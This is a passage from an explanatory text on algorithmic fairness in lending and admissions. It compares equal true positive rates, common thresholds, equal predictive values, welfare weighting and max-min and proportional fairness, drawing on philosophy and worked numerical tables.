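The name "equal opportunity" comes from an older debate in political philosophy. *Formal* equality of opportunity means judging everyone only by their relevant qualifications. For a lender with calibrated scores, this means using the same threshold for everyone. *Substantive* equality of opportunity also requires that everyone have a fair chance to become qualified, but philosophers disagree about what that involves.

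John Rawls held that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that this principle governs opportunities from childhood onwards, so it most directly requires better schools rather than different thresholds. Machine learning researchers have adapted it to selection decisions by asking institutions to ignore qualifications that reflect earlier unequal opportunities.

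*Luck egalitarians* go further and want to remove every effect of luck, including the luck of having rich parents. The economist John Roemer made this practical by comparing people with others who grew up in similar circumstances. For the lender, this could mean lending to the most creditworthy half of each group. L would then get 500 loans, 30 of them to people with a score of 0.2, and its TPR would be 73%, slightly above H's.

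Equal true positive rates fall between the formal and substantive ideals. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari and colleagues (2018) show that equalised odds can be understood as a special case of equality of opportunity if we treat the outcome, such as repaying a loan, as something people are responsible for. That assumption is doubtful when only some borrowers have family savings to fall back on. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, similarly warn that equalised odds can miss unfairness when group membership affects who becomes qualified.

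Suppose L's lower base rate were entirely due to unequal schooling. With equal schooling, 560 of its members would be qualified instead of 371. Equalizing TPRs does nothing specifically for the 189 people who lost the chance to qualify, and that loss may be the greater injustice. A policy meant to make up for poor schools would set L's threshold by the size of that disadvantage, not by the TPRs.

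*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) objects that debates over statistical criteria lead to narrow reforms that leave unjust institutions in place. Hedden also thinks the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm, for example in the tax system, but includes group-specific thresholds among the options. The coin example therefore undermines only the claim that unequal TPRs prove the predictions unfair, and leaves open a lower threshold for L. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) similarly separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution. A lower threshold for L is easier to defend as a way to distribute loans more justly than as a correction to an unfair procedure.

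### Rival aims for the lender

The lender could aim for equal predictive values instead, so that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in either group and refused applicants are equally likely to have defaulted if given a loan. Or it could maximise welfare, giving extra weight to people who are badly off. The table compares these aims with a common threshold and equal TPRs.

| Aim | Loans in H | Loans in L | H's TPR | L's TPR | Lender's payoff |
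|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold of 0.8 | 500 | 100 | 71.4% | 21.6% | 600 |
| Equal PPVs and equal NPVs | about 497 | 100 | 70.9% | 21.6% | about 597 |
| Equal TPRs | 500 | 470 | 71.4% | 71.4% | 415 |
| Welfare, with extra weight on poor applicants | 550 | 400 | 75.9% | 62.0% | 425 |

A common threshold nearly equalises the predictive values in this example, with an NPV of 68.0% for H and 67.7% for L. The way to close that gap with the least loss is to refuse three or four of H's 500 top scorers by lot. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) show that a common threshold usually produces unequal predictive values, even if every score is a person's true probability. They derive the best rule for equalising these values, which may treat the groups differently and decide some cases at random.

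Equal predictive values can also require strange decisions. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, find that the most profitable way to equalise PPVs is sometimes to select the least promising members of one group. For example, suppose 90% of H would repay and nobody in L scored above 0.8. Lending to everyone in H would give it a PPV of 90%, but L's PPV could be at most 80%. To bring H's PPV down to 80%, the lender would have to turn away some of H's safest borrowers. So people who reject equal TPRs because they want applicants with equal prospects to be treated equally should favour a common threshold, not equal predictive values.

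The welfare row assumes that a repaid loan benefits the borrower by one unit and a default harms the borrower by half a unit. A loan at 0.5 then benefits the borrower by 0.25 units on average and costs the lender 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if the borrower's welfare counts at least twice as much as the lender's money. The row gives poor applicants' welfare three times the weight of the lender's money, and other applicants' welfare the same weight as the lender's money. It also assumes that 300 of L's 370 applicants at 0.5 are poor, along with 50 of H's 200.

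Under these assumptions, poor applicants in H get loans at 0.5 and better-off applicants in L don't. The lender's policy now depends on people's circumstances instead of their group, which avoids the objection that it treats equally placed people differently. Kasy (2024) favours this kind of approach in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, arguing that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare both between and within groups. But who should get a loan then depends on estimates of harm and on contestable weights. If a default hurt borrowers as much as a repaid loan helped them, a loan at 0.5 would bring them no benefit on average, and no extra weight could justify it.

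When places are limited, an institution can give priority to the group it serves worst. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* adapts two such rules from economics. *Max-min fairness* maximises the number of qualified students in whichever group has fewer, and *proportional fairness* maximises the product of the two groups' numbers. The next table shows the results of both rules for the earlier college with 600 places.

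| Aim | Places for H | Places for L | Qualified students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 500 | 100 | 480 |
| Proportional fairness | 330 | 270 | 429 |
| Equal TPRs | 320 | 280 | 426 |
| Max-min fairness | 254 | 346 | 406 |

Max-min fairness gives L the most places because it ignores L's lower base rate. Proportional fairness is close to equal TPRs here, but it limits the loss when the college can hardly tell one group's applicants apart. The paper also proposes a version of equal opportunity that counts only the qualified people a college could reach by giving all its places to their group. In this example, it would give H about 324 places and L about 276.

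### Equity in outreach and in selection

Someone can want to help a disadvantaged group, even if that is less efficient, without wanting equal true positive rates. Suppose an agency advertises food assistance, and enrolling a Spanish speaker costs more than enrolling an English speaker. Advertising designed to enrol as many people as possible would reach few Spanish speakers. A taxpayer might prefer to enrol fewer people in total so that more Spanish speakers enrol.

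That preference gives some weight to equity, but it is about how to spend an outreach budget, not whether to accept some people at a score that would disqualify others. The same taxpayer might still object to a lender that accepts an applicant from L at 0.5 and refuses one from H with the same score.
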